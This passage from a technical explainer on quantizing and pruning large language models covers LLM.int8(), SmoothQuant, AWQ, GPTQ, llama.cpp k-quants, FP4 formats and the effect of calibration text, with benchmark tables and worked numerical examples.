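| Original (32-bit) | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| One multiplier per matrix | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| Vector-wise | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| Vector-wise, shifted grid | 25.72 | 15.94 | 14.36 | 13.38 | 13.47 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With simple rounding, the 13-billion-parameter model performs worse than the 6.7-billion one, and vector-wise multipliers repair only part of the damage. The shifted grid does better because it runs from the lowest value to the highest. Most outlier dimensions are always positive or always negative, so a grid that is symmetric around zero wastes many of its levels on values that never occur. Even so, only the 16-bit split restores the original perplexity at 13 billion parameters. At that size, the split accounts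 for nearly all of the improvement. Combined with a multiplier for each token but only one for all the weights, it reaches a perplexity of 12.46.

Xiao and colleagues confirmed the result on OPT-175B while proposing a competing method. The original model averaged 66.9% on seven language tasks, compared with 66.7% for LLM.int8() and 35.5% for plain 8-bit rounding.

The speed results are less favourable. Dettmers and colleagues timed one large matrix multiplication at the dimensions used in various GPT-3 models. LLM.int8() was 1.81 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic for the model with 175 billion parameters and 1.22 times as fast for the one with 13 billion, but slower for those with 6.7 billion or fewer. It takes time to find outliers, round values and convert the results back, and only very large multiplications save enough time to make up for this.

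Generating text with BLOOM-176B on eight A100 GPUs took 253 milliseconds per token with LLM.int8() and 239 without it. The 8-bit version also fitted on three GPUs, where it took 247 milliseconds per token. Xiao and colleagues measured a larger slowdown on the smaller OPT-13B, which took 237 milliseconds to process four 256-token inputs with LLM.int8() and 153 in 16 bits. The main benefit of LLM.int8() is therefore that a model needs fewer or smaller GPUs.

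### Where outlier features come from

To study outlier features, Dettmers and colleagues used a stricter definition than the algorithm's. A dimension counted only if its values exceeded 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. The smallest GPT-2 model had one such dimension and the 13-billion-parameter model had seven. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, a single 2,048-token text produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six dimensions.

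Dettmers and colleagues concluded that better models have more outliers, whatever their size, because the outliers spread smoothly when they ordered the models by perplexity. When the models are ordered by size, the spread seems abrupt. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers affected rises from 65% to 100%, and the share of tokens from 35% to 75%, but the models on either side of this jump came from different developers, EleutherAI and Meta. Outliers are also larger in bigger models. The median value of the most common one had a magnitude of about 16 at 2.7 billion parameters, 40 at 6.7 billion and 58 at 13 billion.

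Trained models depend on these few outlier dimensions, so the outliers can't simply be cut off. Setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%. Zeroing the outlier dimensions also reduced the average share of attention going to the most attended token from about 40% to about 20%.

More recent measurements also show that model size is a poor predictor of how large activations get. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, recorded the largest activation in each of 27 recent checkpoints. It was about 700,000 in Google's Gemma3-27B-it but under 1,000 in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than comparable models that use all of them.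 These numbers are not directly comparable with those of Dettmers and colleagues, because the peaks, often called massive activations, typically occur at a single token position, while Dettmers and colleagues' outlier features affect most tokens. When Chen and colleagues rounded activations to 8 bits with a single multiplier, models with higher peaks had larger errors.

One likely cause of these outliers is the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights during training. Most language models use Adam or a variant, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight and so treats individual dimensions as special. *S2D* (2026) cites evidence that models trained with Adam develop strong outliers, while models trained with plain gradient descent largely do not. Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with a different optimizer, and *The Life Cycle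 of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that it lacks the usual outliers. *TWEO* (2025) attributes outliers to the weights, arguing that training gradually aligns two successive matrices within a block, so that the second picks up exactly the direction that the first amplifies, largely regardless of what the text means.

Other work suggests that outliers have a function. They tend to occur at tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of the text, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes them as implicit biases on attention. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether outliers arise because one vector has to serve too many purposes, by giving models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their output. The outliers formed again inside the new channel.

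These findings are compatible. A model trained in the usual way comes to rely on its outliers, so removing them afterwards does a lot of harm, but Park and colleagues' model suggests that a language model can learn to work without them. Compression methods have to work with models as developers have trained them, and most of those models have outliers.

### SmoothQuant

SmoothQuant keeps all the multiplications in linear layers in 8 bits by making the outliers smaller first. It divides each input dimension j by a factor sⱼ and multiplies the weights for that dimension by the same factor, which leaves the exact output unchanged:

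Y = (X diag(s)⁻¹)(diag(s) W)

The factor depends on the largest activation and the largest weight in that dimension:

sⱼ = max|Xⱼ|^α / max|Wⱼ|^(1−α)

The setting α determines how much of the difficulty moves from the activations to the weights. At α = 0.5, the largest activation and the largest weight in each dimension end up equal. In the worked example, the factor for the outlier is √(60 / 0.02) ≈ 54.8, which changes both the activation of 60 and its weight of 0.02 to 1.10. The other activations become 0.39, −0.49 and 0.66, and their weights 0.39, −0.49 and −0.66. The largest activation is now less than three times the smallest in magnitude, down from 200 times. Eight-bit multiplication gives 1.151, which is about as accurate as the result from the split.

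Real weight matrices are fairly uniform, so they can absorb some, but only some, of the activations' range. On OPT-175B, Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy held up only for α between 0.4 and 0.6. At lower values the activations were too hard to round, and at higher values the weights were. The best value varies by model. They used 0.75 for GLM-130B, which has many more outliers, and 0.85 for Llama-2-7B.

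Unlike LLM.int8(), SmoothQuant needs calibration text, because it relies on measuring the largest activations in advance. Xiao and colleagues used 512 random sentences from the Pile, a large text collection. Because this is done in advance, the software can usually fold the division into the preceding layer's weights, where it adds no computation at run time.

The fastest version also fixes the activation multipliers in advance. It averaged 66.8% on OPT-175B, about the same as LLM.int8(), and ran up to 1.5 times as fast as the 16-bit model in the same software. On BLOOM-176B it lost 0.8 points, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to differences between the calibration text and the test questions.

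### 8-bit inference today

Users can turn on LLM.int8() with a single setting when loading a model, according to Hugging Face's documentation for *bitsandbytes*, the library that implements it. The default outlier threshold is still 6, though small or fine-tuned models may need a lower one.

Software for serving many users at once tends to follow SmoothQuant. The *INT8 W8A8* guide for vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, applies SmoothQuant with α = 0.8 and then rounds the weights with GPTQ, using 512 chat conversations as calibration text. Two builds labelled "8-bit" can therefore come from quite different procedures.

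Newer GPUs support FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Its values lie close together near zero and further apart away from it, so an outlier does less harm. With a single multiplier, a common version of FP8 reproduces the activations 0.3, −0.8, 1.1 and 60 as about 0.30, −0.80, 1.07 and 60. Dettmers and colleagues expected FP8 to outperform 8-bit integers, but GPUs did not support it at the time. vLLM's *Compression Schemes* now recommends FP8 for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, and vLLM's FP8 scheme needs no calibration text.

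NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs are losing support for 8-bit integers. *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (Chen, 2026) examines NVIDIA's specifications and the source code of two serving engines. The B200 is rated equally fast for 8-bit integers and FP8, but the later B300 runs 8-bit integers at about a thirtieth of its FP8 rate. By default, vLLM loads an 8-bit integer model on either GPU, then stops with an error when it first tries to run it. Users can switch to general-purpose code that is slower to optimise, but Chen did not measure its speed on the B300.

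Rounding activations to fewer than 8 bits still reduces accuracy. Newer methods rotate the activations before rounding, which spreads each outlier over many dimensions. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026) tested three methods that use this or a similar transformation, with both weights and activations in 4 bits. On Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on five multiple-choice tasks fell from 66.3% to 49.6% with the best of the three. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, accuracy stayed at 66% or higher.

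## How do AWQ and GPTQ store weights in 4 bits?

AWQ and GPTQ both turn a model's weights into 4-bit integers and give each small group of weights its own scale. Plain round-to-nearest can use the same file format, so the methods differ in the numbers they produce. Before rounding, AWQ enlarges the weights that multiply large inputs, which makes their errors smaller. GPTQ rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the columns not yet rounded to offset each error. Both methods leave the activations in 16 bits.

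### Rounding in groups

With 4 bits, each weight in a group becomes an integer q between 0 and 15. The software also stores a scale Δ, which is the distance between neighbouring grid values, and an offset m, which is the lowest weight in the group. It recovers each weight as

w ≈ m + Δq

If the weights in a group run from −0.6 to 0.9, the 15 steps cover a range of 1.5, so Δ is 0.1. A weight of 0.13 lies 7.3 steps above the bottom and rounds to 7 steps, which is 0.1, an error of 0.03. If the group also contains a weight of 2.4, the range doubles to 3.0, Δ becomes 0.2, and the 0.13 rounds to 0.2, an error of 0.07. With smaller groups, a large weight like this affects fewer other weights, but more scales and offsets are needed.

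A "4-bit" model takes more than 4 bits per weight because each group of weights also needs a scale and an offset. If these have 16 bits each, a group of 64 weights needs 64 × 4 + 32 = 288 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. A group of 32 needs 5 bits per weight, and a group of 128 needs 4.25. Some formats store the offset as a 4-bit position on the grid, which reduces the total for groups of 128 to about 4.16 bits per weight. In a model with 8 billion weights, the difference between 4.5 and 5 bits per weight is half a gigabyte.

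Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared group sizes in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The study measured how much quantization lowered the probability each model assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. Using groups of 32 weights instead of 64 reduced this loss by 25–32%.

Adding a bit to each integer reduces the rounding error more. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the usual approximation, in which errors are spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 and their average square is Δ²/12. A fifth bit doubles the number of grid values and so roughly halves Δ, which cuts the average squared error to about a quarter.

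### Which weights matter most

AWQ is based on an experiment with Meta's OPT models. Lin and colleagues rounded the weights to 3 bits in groups of 128 but left a few input channels in 16 bits. An input channel is a column of W, which holds all the weights that multiply the same input. They chose the channels by activation size, by weight size, or at random. The perplexities below are for WikiText.

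| Model | Original | All channels rounded | 1% kept, by activations | 1% kept, by weights | 1% kept, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 14.62 | 119.00 | 16.91 | 98.55 | 109.38 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 23.54 | 11.39 | 22.37 | 24.23 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 46.04 | 10.43 | 48.96 | 42.00 |

Leaving the 1% of channels with the largest activations unquantized reverses most of the increase in perplexity. On OPT-6.7B, leaving even 0.1% unquantized lowers perplexity to 11.58, and going from 1% to 3% barely improves it. Choosing channels by the size of their weights is only slightly better than choosing them at random on the two smaller models, and worse on OPT-13B.

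Rounding changes a weight by at most half a step, however large the weight is, and the resulting error in the output is that change times the input. Within a group, the input therefore largely determines which rounding errors matter. Pruning, by contrast, removes the entire weight, so Wanda's score must also include the weight's size.

### Scaling instead of 16-bit channels

Hardware handles a mix of 4-bit and 16-bit channels poorly, so Lin and colleagues dropped the 16-bit ones from the final method. More recent measurements support this concern. *FAMPWQ* (2026), which introduces a method that varies the number of bits per weight, reports that its models run up to 42% faster than 16-bit ones. AWQ, with 4 bits throughout, runs a 7-billion-parameter model 2.44 times as fast and a 13-billion-parameter one 2.10 times as fast. The mixed models were more accurate than uniform ones with the same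 average number of bits.

AWQ protects the important channels by scaling them. It multiplies a column of weights by a factor s greater than 1 and divides the matching input by s, which leaves the exact output unchanged. The rounding error does change. For a grid with step Δ, rounding gives

Q(w) = Δ × Round(w / Δ)

and the error in the output is

Δ × r × x

where x is the input and r is the distance from w/Δ to the nearest integer. This distance lies between 0 and 0.5 and averages about 0.25. After scaling, the layer computes Q(sw) × (x/s), and the error becomes

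Δ′ × r′ × x / s

Here Δ′ is the step that the group needs after scaling, and r′ again averages about 0.25. On average, the new error is therefore the old one times

(Δ′ / Δ) × (1 / s)

Scaling one column usually leaves the step almost unchanged, because the group's largest weights tend to lie in other columns. The error then shrinks by a factor of about s.

In the earlier example, a weight of 0.13 was rounded to 0.2 with a step of 0.2, giving an error of 0.07. Scaling the weight by s = 2 gives 0.26, which also rounds to 0.2. The layer now multiplies this by half the input, so the effective weight is 0.1 and the error is 0.03. If the input is 10, the exact contribution to the output is 1.3. Plain rounding gives 2.0, while the scaled version gives 0.2 × 5 = 1.0.

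This improvement is only an average, and the error on an individual weight can increase. With the same step, a weight of 0.19 rounds to 0.2, an error of 0.01. Multiplying the weight by s = 1.5 first gives 0.285, which also rounds to 0.2, and dividing by 1.5 then gives 0.133, an error of 0.057.

Scaling also stops helping when it enlarges the group's range. If AWQ doubled the 2.4 in the example, the range would grow from 3.0 to 5.4 and the step from 0.2 to 0.36, so every other weight in the group would round less accurately. Lin and colleagues measured this trade-off on OPT-6.7B at 3 bits by scaling the 1% of channels with the largest activations:

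| Factor s | Share of steps that changed | Average error of the scaled channels, relative to s = 1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 23.54 |
| 1.25 | 2.8% | 0.804 | 12.87 |
| 1.5 | 4.4% | 0.676 | 12.48 |
| 2 | 8.2% | 0.519 | 11.92 |
| 4 | 21.2% | 0.303 | 12.36 |

A scaling factor of 4 reduces the error in the scaled channels the most, but perplexity is lowest with a factor of 2 because the larger factor adds more error to the other channels.

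AWQ does not need to keep some weights at higher precision, as *Towards Green AI* (2026) explains, and an AWQ build has no separate set of such weights inside its quantized layers. The experiment with 16-bit channels has led to some confusion about this. *Beyond Perplexity* describes AWQ as keeping important weights in 16 bits, and *WINDQuant* (2026) cites AWQ for a scheme that keeps the top 2–3% of weights in 8 bits.

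### How AWQ finds the scales

A layer can have thousands of input channels, and each needs its own factor. Lin and colleagues look for the factors that minimise the layer output error:

‖Q(W diag(s)) diag(s)⁻¹X − WX‖

Gradient methods do not work directly here, because rounding jumps from one value to the next, and Lin and colleagues found that the usual approximations converged unreliably. They therefore tie all the factors in a layer to a single number α:

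sⱼ = (average magnitude of input j)^α

AWQ tries 20 values of α between 0 and 1 and keeps the one with the lowest error. At α = 0 every factor is 1, so nothing changes. If one input averages 16 and another averages 1, their factors are 4 and 1 at α = 0.5, and 16 and 1 at α = 1. AWQ then tries narrowing each group's range, which cuts off its most extreme weights but gives the others a finer grid.

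AWQ takes its measurements from a small sample of the Pile. It uses the sample only to find average magnitudes and to compare 20 candidates per layer, which limits how much it can overfit. As with SmoothQuant, the division by s usually adds no computation when the model runs.

AWQ's search recovers about as much accuracy as keeping 1% of channels in 16 bits. At 3 bits, both methods gave OPT-6.7B a perplexity of 11.39, while a fixed scaling factor of 2 gave 11.92. AWQ was slightly worse than the 16-bit channels on OPT-13B (10.56 against 10.43) and slightly better on OPT-30B (9.77 against 9.85).

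However, SmoothQuant scales to make the activations easier to round, whereas AWQ never rounds activations and scales only to reduce the rounding error in weights that multiply large inputs.

### GPTQ's rounding with compensation

GPTQ leaves the inputs as they are and lets the errors of different weights cancel. After it rounds a weight, it changes the weights in the same row that it has not yet rounded, so that the output stays as close as possible to the original. It applies the Optimal Brain Surgeon correction with one change. Pruning moves a weight w_q to zero, whereas quantization moves it to the nearest grid value, quant(w_q). The correction to the remaining weights is therefore

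δ = −((w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq) × (column q of H⁻¹)

where H is XXᵀ, restricted to the weights that GPTQ has not yet rounded. With quant(w_q) set to zero, this is the formula that SparseGPT uses for pruning.

For example, suppose a row contains the weights 0.13 and 0.34, the grid consists of multiples of 0.2, and the two inputs have the same size and a correlation of 0.8. Round-to-nearest raises the weights to 0.2 and 0.4. Because their inputs tend to rise and fall together, the two errors add up. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0.2, an increase of 0.07. It then lowers the second by 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.056, to 0.284, which rounds to 0.2.

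The second weight has moved further from its original value than it did under round-to-nearest, yet the output is more accurate. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the squared output error is

- for round-to-nearest, 0.07² + 0.06² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.07 × 0.06 ≈ 0.0152
- for GPTQ, 0.07² + 0.14² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.07 × 0.14 ≈ 0.0088

AWQ would never make this choice, because it rounds every weight to the nearest value once it has set the scales.

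The idea comes from Optimal Brain Quantization, an earlier method that always rounds the weight with the smallest error cost next. That order differs from row to row, so each row needs its own sequence of matrix inverses. The method took about an hour for an image classifier with 25 million parameters, which made it hopeless for large language models. Frantar and colleagues made three changes:

1. GPTQ rounds all rows in the same column order, a shortcut that two of the same researchers reused in SparseGPT a few months later. This costs little accuracy, probably because the earlier method leaves its most difficult weights until the end, when few others remain to compensate for them.
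2. It works on blocks of 128 columns and updates the columns outside a block only once the block is finished. The results are the same, but the GPU moves much less data, which makes very large models about ten times faster to quantize.
3. It computes the necessary parts of the inverses in advance with a Cholesky decomposition, a numerically stable way of factoring a matrix. Without this, small numerical errors build up and can push the remaining weights in the wrong direction. Frantar and colleagues found that this almost certainly happens in at least a few layers of any model with more than a few billion parameters.

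GPTQ works with almost any quantization grid. If the weights are split into groups, it can set each group's scale when it reaches that group, using the weights as corrected so far. A common option, added later, reorders the columns so that those with the largest inputs are quantized first, while many other weights can still be adjusted to compensate for the error.

### The original results

Frantar and colleagues showed in 2022 that 3 or 4 bits could be enough for the largest open models of the time, using one scale per row, without groups. At 4 bits, GPTQ raised the perplexity of OPT-175B from 8.34 to 8.37, and round-to-nearest to 10.54. At 3 bits, perplexity was 8.68 with GPTQ and about 7,300 with round-to-nearest. The 3-bit model took up 63 gigabytes and ran on one 80-gigabyte GPU instead of five.

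Groups make round-to-nearest much harder to beat. Lin and colleagues compared the methods in 2023 with groups of 128. The table shows WikiText perplexities for Llama-2, with the reordered version of GPTQ:

| Model | Original | Nearest, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ, 4 bits | Nearest, 3 bits | GPTQ, 3 bits | AWQ, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.73 | 5.63 | 5.60 | 6.66 | 6.42 | 6.24 |
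| Llama-2-13B | 4.88 | 4.98 | 4.99 | 4.97 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.32 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.32 | 3.46 | 3.43 | 3.41 | 3.98 | 3.86 | 3.74 |

AWQ is best in every case, but at 4 bits the differences are small. On the 13-billion-parameter model, all three methods are within 0.02 of each other. The choice of method matters more at 3 bits. Column order can also matter. On the first LLaMA-7B at 3 bits, GPTQ without reordering scored 8.81, worse than round-to-nearest at 7.01. Reordering the columns lowered GPTQ's score to 6.53.

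AWQ and GPTQ can also be combined, since AWQ sets the scales and GPTQ determines how the weights are rounded. At 2 bits with groups of 64 weights, OPT-2.7B had a perplexity of 28.15 with GPTQ alone and 25.70 with both methods. The original model's perplexity is 12.47, so neither quantized version is of much practical use.

### K-quants

Many people who run models on their own computers use llama.cpp, an open-source program with its own file formats. Its older 4-bit formats divide the weights into blocks of 32. Q4_0 stores one scale per block, and Q4_1 adds an offset. The newer k-quants use two levels of scales.

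Modular's documentation page *block_Q4_K* lists the contents of one block of the main 4-bit type. Each block holds 256 weights, divided into eight groups of 32. Every group has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, which are multiples of two 16-bit numbers that the whole block shares. The weights take 128 bytes, the group scales and minimums 12, and the shared numbers 4. The total is 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight, which is as much as simple storage uses with larger groups of 64.

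A finished file usually mixes several quantization types. The popular Q4_K_M stores some matrices in more bits than others. This can reduce the error considerably for a slight increase in size, according to Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide. Llama-3.1-8B takes 4.89 bits per weight in Q4_K_M and 4.67 in the smaller Q4_K_S, according to llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation. These figures can vary by model, and Kaya's 3-billion-parameter builds in Q4_K_M averaged 5.00 bits.

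K-quants don't need calibration text, but llama.cpp's documentation highly recommends supplying an importance matrix, which a companion program computes from sample text. Two Q4_K_M files of the same model can therefore contain different weights.

Kurt tested 13 of these formats on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without an importance matrix. Q4_0 and Q4_K_S both shrink the file by about 71%, but Q4_K_S had lower perplexity (7.62 against 7.74, with 7.32 for the original) and a higher average on five benchmarks (69.2 against 68.0, with 69.5 for the original). One 5-bit format scored 69.9, slightly above the original, so differences of half a point probably mean little. The 1.2-point benchmark lead of Q4_K_S over Q4_0 is larger than that, but it comes from a single model.

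### MXFP4 and NVFP4

MXFP4 and NVFP4 replace the evenly spaced grid with 4-bit floating-point numbers. The available magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each positive or negative. They are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can multiply numbers in both formats directly, whereas software for AWQ and GPTQ models normally converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying.

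MXFP4 and NVFP4 differ in their scales. MXFP4, an open industry standard, gives each block of 32 values an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two, so it uses 4.25 bits per weight. NVFP4, which NVIDIA developed, gives each block of 16 values an 8-bit floating-point scale and adds one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix, so it uses about 4.5 bits per weight.

Restricting the scale to powers of two can waste much of the grid. If the largest weight in a block is 0.9, the ideal scale is 0.9 / 6 = 0.15. MXFP4 has to use either 0.125, which clips the weight to 0.75, or 0.25, which extends the grid to 1.5. An NVFP4 scale can come within a few percent of 0.15.

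These formats define the values a weight can take, and a method such as GPTQ then assigns one of those values to each weight. Developers can apply GPTQ's compensation to a floating-point grid as well as an integer one.

### AWQ and GPTQ in 2026

Kaya's tests include AWQ, GPTQ and MXFP4 builds of the same models, all made with the software library mlx-lm. The table shows the loss in log-likelihood per token on the original model's replies, where 0.1 corresponds to a perplexity about 10% higher:

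| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest, groups of 32 | 5.00 | 0.108 | 0.026 | 0.104 |
| Nearest, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.138 |
| AWQ, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 0.080 | 0.032 | not built |
| GPTQ, groups of 64 | 4.50 | failed | 0.043 | not built |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | 0.069 | 0.221 |

AWQ improves on round-to-nearest at the same size in both models. On Qwen2.5-3B it also beats the larger build with groups of 32. MXFP4 does worst throughout, by more than its slightly smaller size would suggest. But the MXFP4 builds used plain rounding, so this result is weak evidence of how MXFP4 would do with a better rounding method.

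GPTQ was slightly worse than round-to-nearest on Llama-3.2-3B, and its build of Qwen2.5-3B was unusable, with a loss of 9.3. A second build with some layers in 6 bits failed the same way, so Kaya attributes the failure to the GPTQ step on this model. The fault may be in one implementation rather than in the algorithm, but anyone who downloaded such a file would have the same problem.

Results are more even on larger models. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* compares AWQ, GPTQ and round-to-nearest at 4 bits on seven Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Average accuracy on the five multiple-choice tasks is 59.2% with AWQ, 58.9% with GPTQ and 58.3% with round-to-nearest, compared with 60.5% for the original models. AWQ scored highest on four models, GPTQ on two and round-to-nearest on one. The order of AWQ and GPTQ can reverse even between models of the same size. On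 Llama-3.1-70B, GPTQ scored 77.8% and AWQ 75.1%, but on Llama-2-70B, AWQ scored 73.2% and GPTQ 69.1%.

AWQ and GPTQ may differ more on tasks that require the model to write out a solution. With WikiText as the calibration text, He and colleagues found almost no difference between them on commonsense questions, but AWQ scored higher in mathematics on both models tested. It scored 36.5% against GPTQ's 31.2% on LLaMA3-8B, and 47.3% against 35.9% on Qwen2.5-7B. In code generation on Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ scored 62.1% and GPTQ scored 34.0%. This result probably exaggerates GPTQ's weakness, because GPTQ's score rose to 57.7% when they used 16 calibration samples instead of 128.

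AWQ therefore looks like the safer choice of the two at 4 bits, though its average advantage on multiple-choice questions is small. How either compares with k-quants is less clear, because Kurt did not test AWQ or GPTQ, and Kaya's likelihood figures do not apply to llama.cpp, which runs the models with different software. In practice, the choice often depends on the software, since llama.cpp requires its own file format and GPU servers commonly load AWQ or GPTQ builds. Researchers are still revising GPTQ's central compensation step, and *G²PTQ* (2026) proposes a more general form of it.

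## What does the calibration text do, and which text works best?

Wanda, SparseGPT, AWQ and GPTQ all run a small text sample through the model before compressing it, so different samples can produce different compressed models. The choice of text usually changes average scores on commonsense tasks by less than two points in 4-bit quantization, but in pruning it can determine whether the model can still write code. At high sparsity, a mixture of general text, commonsense questions, code and mathematics works much better than web text alone, though no single source is best for everything.

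### What each method measures

Magnitude pruning and LLM.int8() need no calibration text. Wanda uses the text to measure the norm of each input, and AWQ uses it to measure each input's average magnitude and compare candidate scales. SparseGPT and GPTQ use it to compute XXᵀ, which also captures the correlations between inputs.

Suppose Wanda must remove one of two weights, 0.4 and 0.3, in the same row. If their inputs have norms of 10 and 4 on web text, the scores are 4.0 and 1.2, and Wanda removes the 0.3. If the norms on program code are 2 and 9, the scores are 0.8 and 2.7, and Wanda removes the 0.4. A model calibrated only on web text would therefore lose the weight that matters more for code.

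SparseGPT needs more calibration text than Wanda because it estimates the correlations between a layer's inputs, which far outnumber the input norms that Wanda estimates. Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, compressed LLaMA-7B using different amounts of text from C4. Increasing the text from one sequence of 2,048 tokens to 128 sequences lowered Wanda's perplexity from 12.5 to 11.6 and SparseGPT's from 55.3 to 11.1. A single sequence has fewer tokens than the layer has inputs, which is too few to determine all the correlations. GPTQ uses the same correlations, but its perplexity fell only from 6.13 to 5.90, probably because rounding a weight does much less damage than deleting it.

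Using more than 128 calibration sequences adds little accuracy. Increasing the number to 512 raised SparseGPT's average accuracy by 0.4 points, while the other methods had levelled off after a few sequences.

### The Pile, C4 and WikiText

Ideally, calibration text resembles the model's training data. Few developers publish that data, so researchers use public collections instead.

The Pile, which supplied the samples for AWQ and SmoothQuant, is an 800-gigabyte collection of many kinds of text, including medical abstracts from PubMed and emails from the energy company Enron. Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024) note in *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* that it is no longer distributed because of copyright violations. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, contains English web pages that passed automatic quality filters. WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles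 that human editors have rated "Good" or "Featured".

Perplexity is usually measured on WikiText, so calibrating on encyclopedic text can make a compressed model look better than it is. When Williams and Aletras pruned LLaMA-7B with SparseGPT, calibrating on Wikipedia gave a lower WikiText perplexity than calibrating on C4 (9.96 against 11.06) but a lower average accuracy on language tasks (52.0% against 53.9%).

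Researchers normally pick the 128 sequences at random, and for C4 they often sample only the first of its many files. The choice of sample alone can affect the result. With ten different samples of C4, LLaMA-7B models pruned with SparseGPT scored between 66.4% and 73.0% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Such differences may not show up in perplexity. For Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on LLaMA, ten samples of news articles gave nearly the same perplexity (mean 12.72, standard deviation 0.18), but BoolQ accuracy ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%. Williams and Aletras therefore recommend publishing the calibration text itself, since the same random seed can select different passages in different software versions.

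### Cleaned Alpaca and the Align set

The collections above contain mostly ordinary documents, whereas chat models are used mainly to answer requests. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) built two sets of requests and responses to find which weights in Llama-2 chat models matter for refusal and which matter for other tasks.

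The first set comes from Alpaca-Cleaned, a corrected version of a public collection of instructions and answers. Wei and colleagues searched it for sensitive phrases and removed the safety-related pairs, leaving 45,874 pairs. Otherwise, a set meant to represent ordinary helpfulness could have included refusals.

The second set, which later work calls Align, starts from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions. Wei and colleagues kept 100 of these for testing, gave the other 420 to Llama-2-7B-chat, and collected its refusals. This produced 7,220 pairs of instructions and responses, or about 17 per instruction. A shorter version keeps only the words in each response that signal refusal, such as "I am sorry", because they strongly influence the rest of the answer.

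For each calculation, Wei and colleagues sampled 128 pairs and counted only the activations from the response. With the Align set, Wanda's norms therefore come from the tokens of the refusal, not those of the harmful request. The samples are also much smaller than the standard C4 sample of 262,144 tokens. At the average lengths the paper reports, 128 Align pairs contain about 22,500 tokens and 128 Alpaca pairs about 15,200. That is probably enough to estimate Wanda's norms, but it gives SparseGPT much less information about correlations between activations. Researchers have since used both sets to test whether the choice of calibration text affects refusal.

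### How much the source matters on average

The papers that introduced SparseGPT and Wanda treated the methods as robust to the choice of calibration text. Williams and Aletras tested this by making 1,800 compressed models. They took ten samples from each of five sources: C4, Wikipedia, news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and two collections made for training language models, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They used each sample to compress nine LLaMA, Vicuna and OPT models with four methods, pruning in the 2:4 pattern and quantizing to 4 bits. One of the methods, SpQR, keeps outlier weights in higher precision.

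For each model, the table compares the best and worst of the 50 samples by average accuracy. The range covers the nine models.

| Method | Gap between best and worst sample, in points |
|---|---|
| SpQR | 0.6–1.0 |
| GPTQ | 0.9–1.6 |
| Wanda | 0.6–2.9 |
| SparseGPT | 2.4–4.8 |

With SparseGPT, RefinedWeb gave the highest accuracy for eight of the nine models, and Wikipedia the lowest for eight. The largest difference between sources was on Vicuna-7B, which averaged 56.3% with RefinedWeb and 52.7% with news articles. With Wanda, no source was consistently best. RefinedWeb gave the lowest accuracy on LLaMA-7B, though the five sources differed by at most 0.5 points.

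Williams and Aletras call the variation between calibration texts substantial, but later researchers have cited the same study as evidence that the effect is modest. An average over many tasks can support either reading, because the average may change by only two points while one task changes by ten. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which a Wanda-pruned OPT model classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative with 77.4% accuracy after calibration on one text and 55.1%, not far above guessing, on another.

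Some methods are less sensitive to the calibration text. *Compression Trinity* (2026) reports similar results with every calibration set it used for SLiM, which combines pruning and 4-bit quantization with small added matrices, but part of the evidence is WikiText perplexity, a poor test for this purpose. In *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026), a study of structured pruning, ShortGPT removed the same layers regardless of the text, while SliceGPT, which deletes rows and columns, was highly sensitive to it.

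### Text generated by the model itself

If the training data is secret, the model can generate calibration text to use instead. Williams and colleagues prompted the model with only the beginning-of-text token. Because the model learned to imitate its training data, its output should resemble that data. For multilingual models, they restricted the first word to a list of common English words so that the calibration text would match the English tests.

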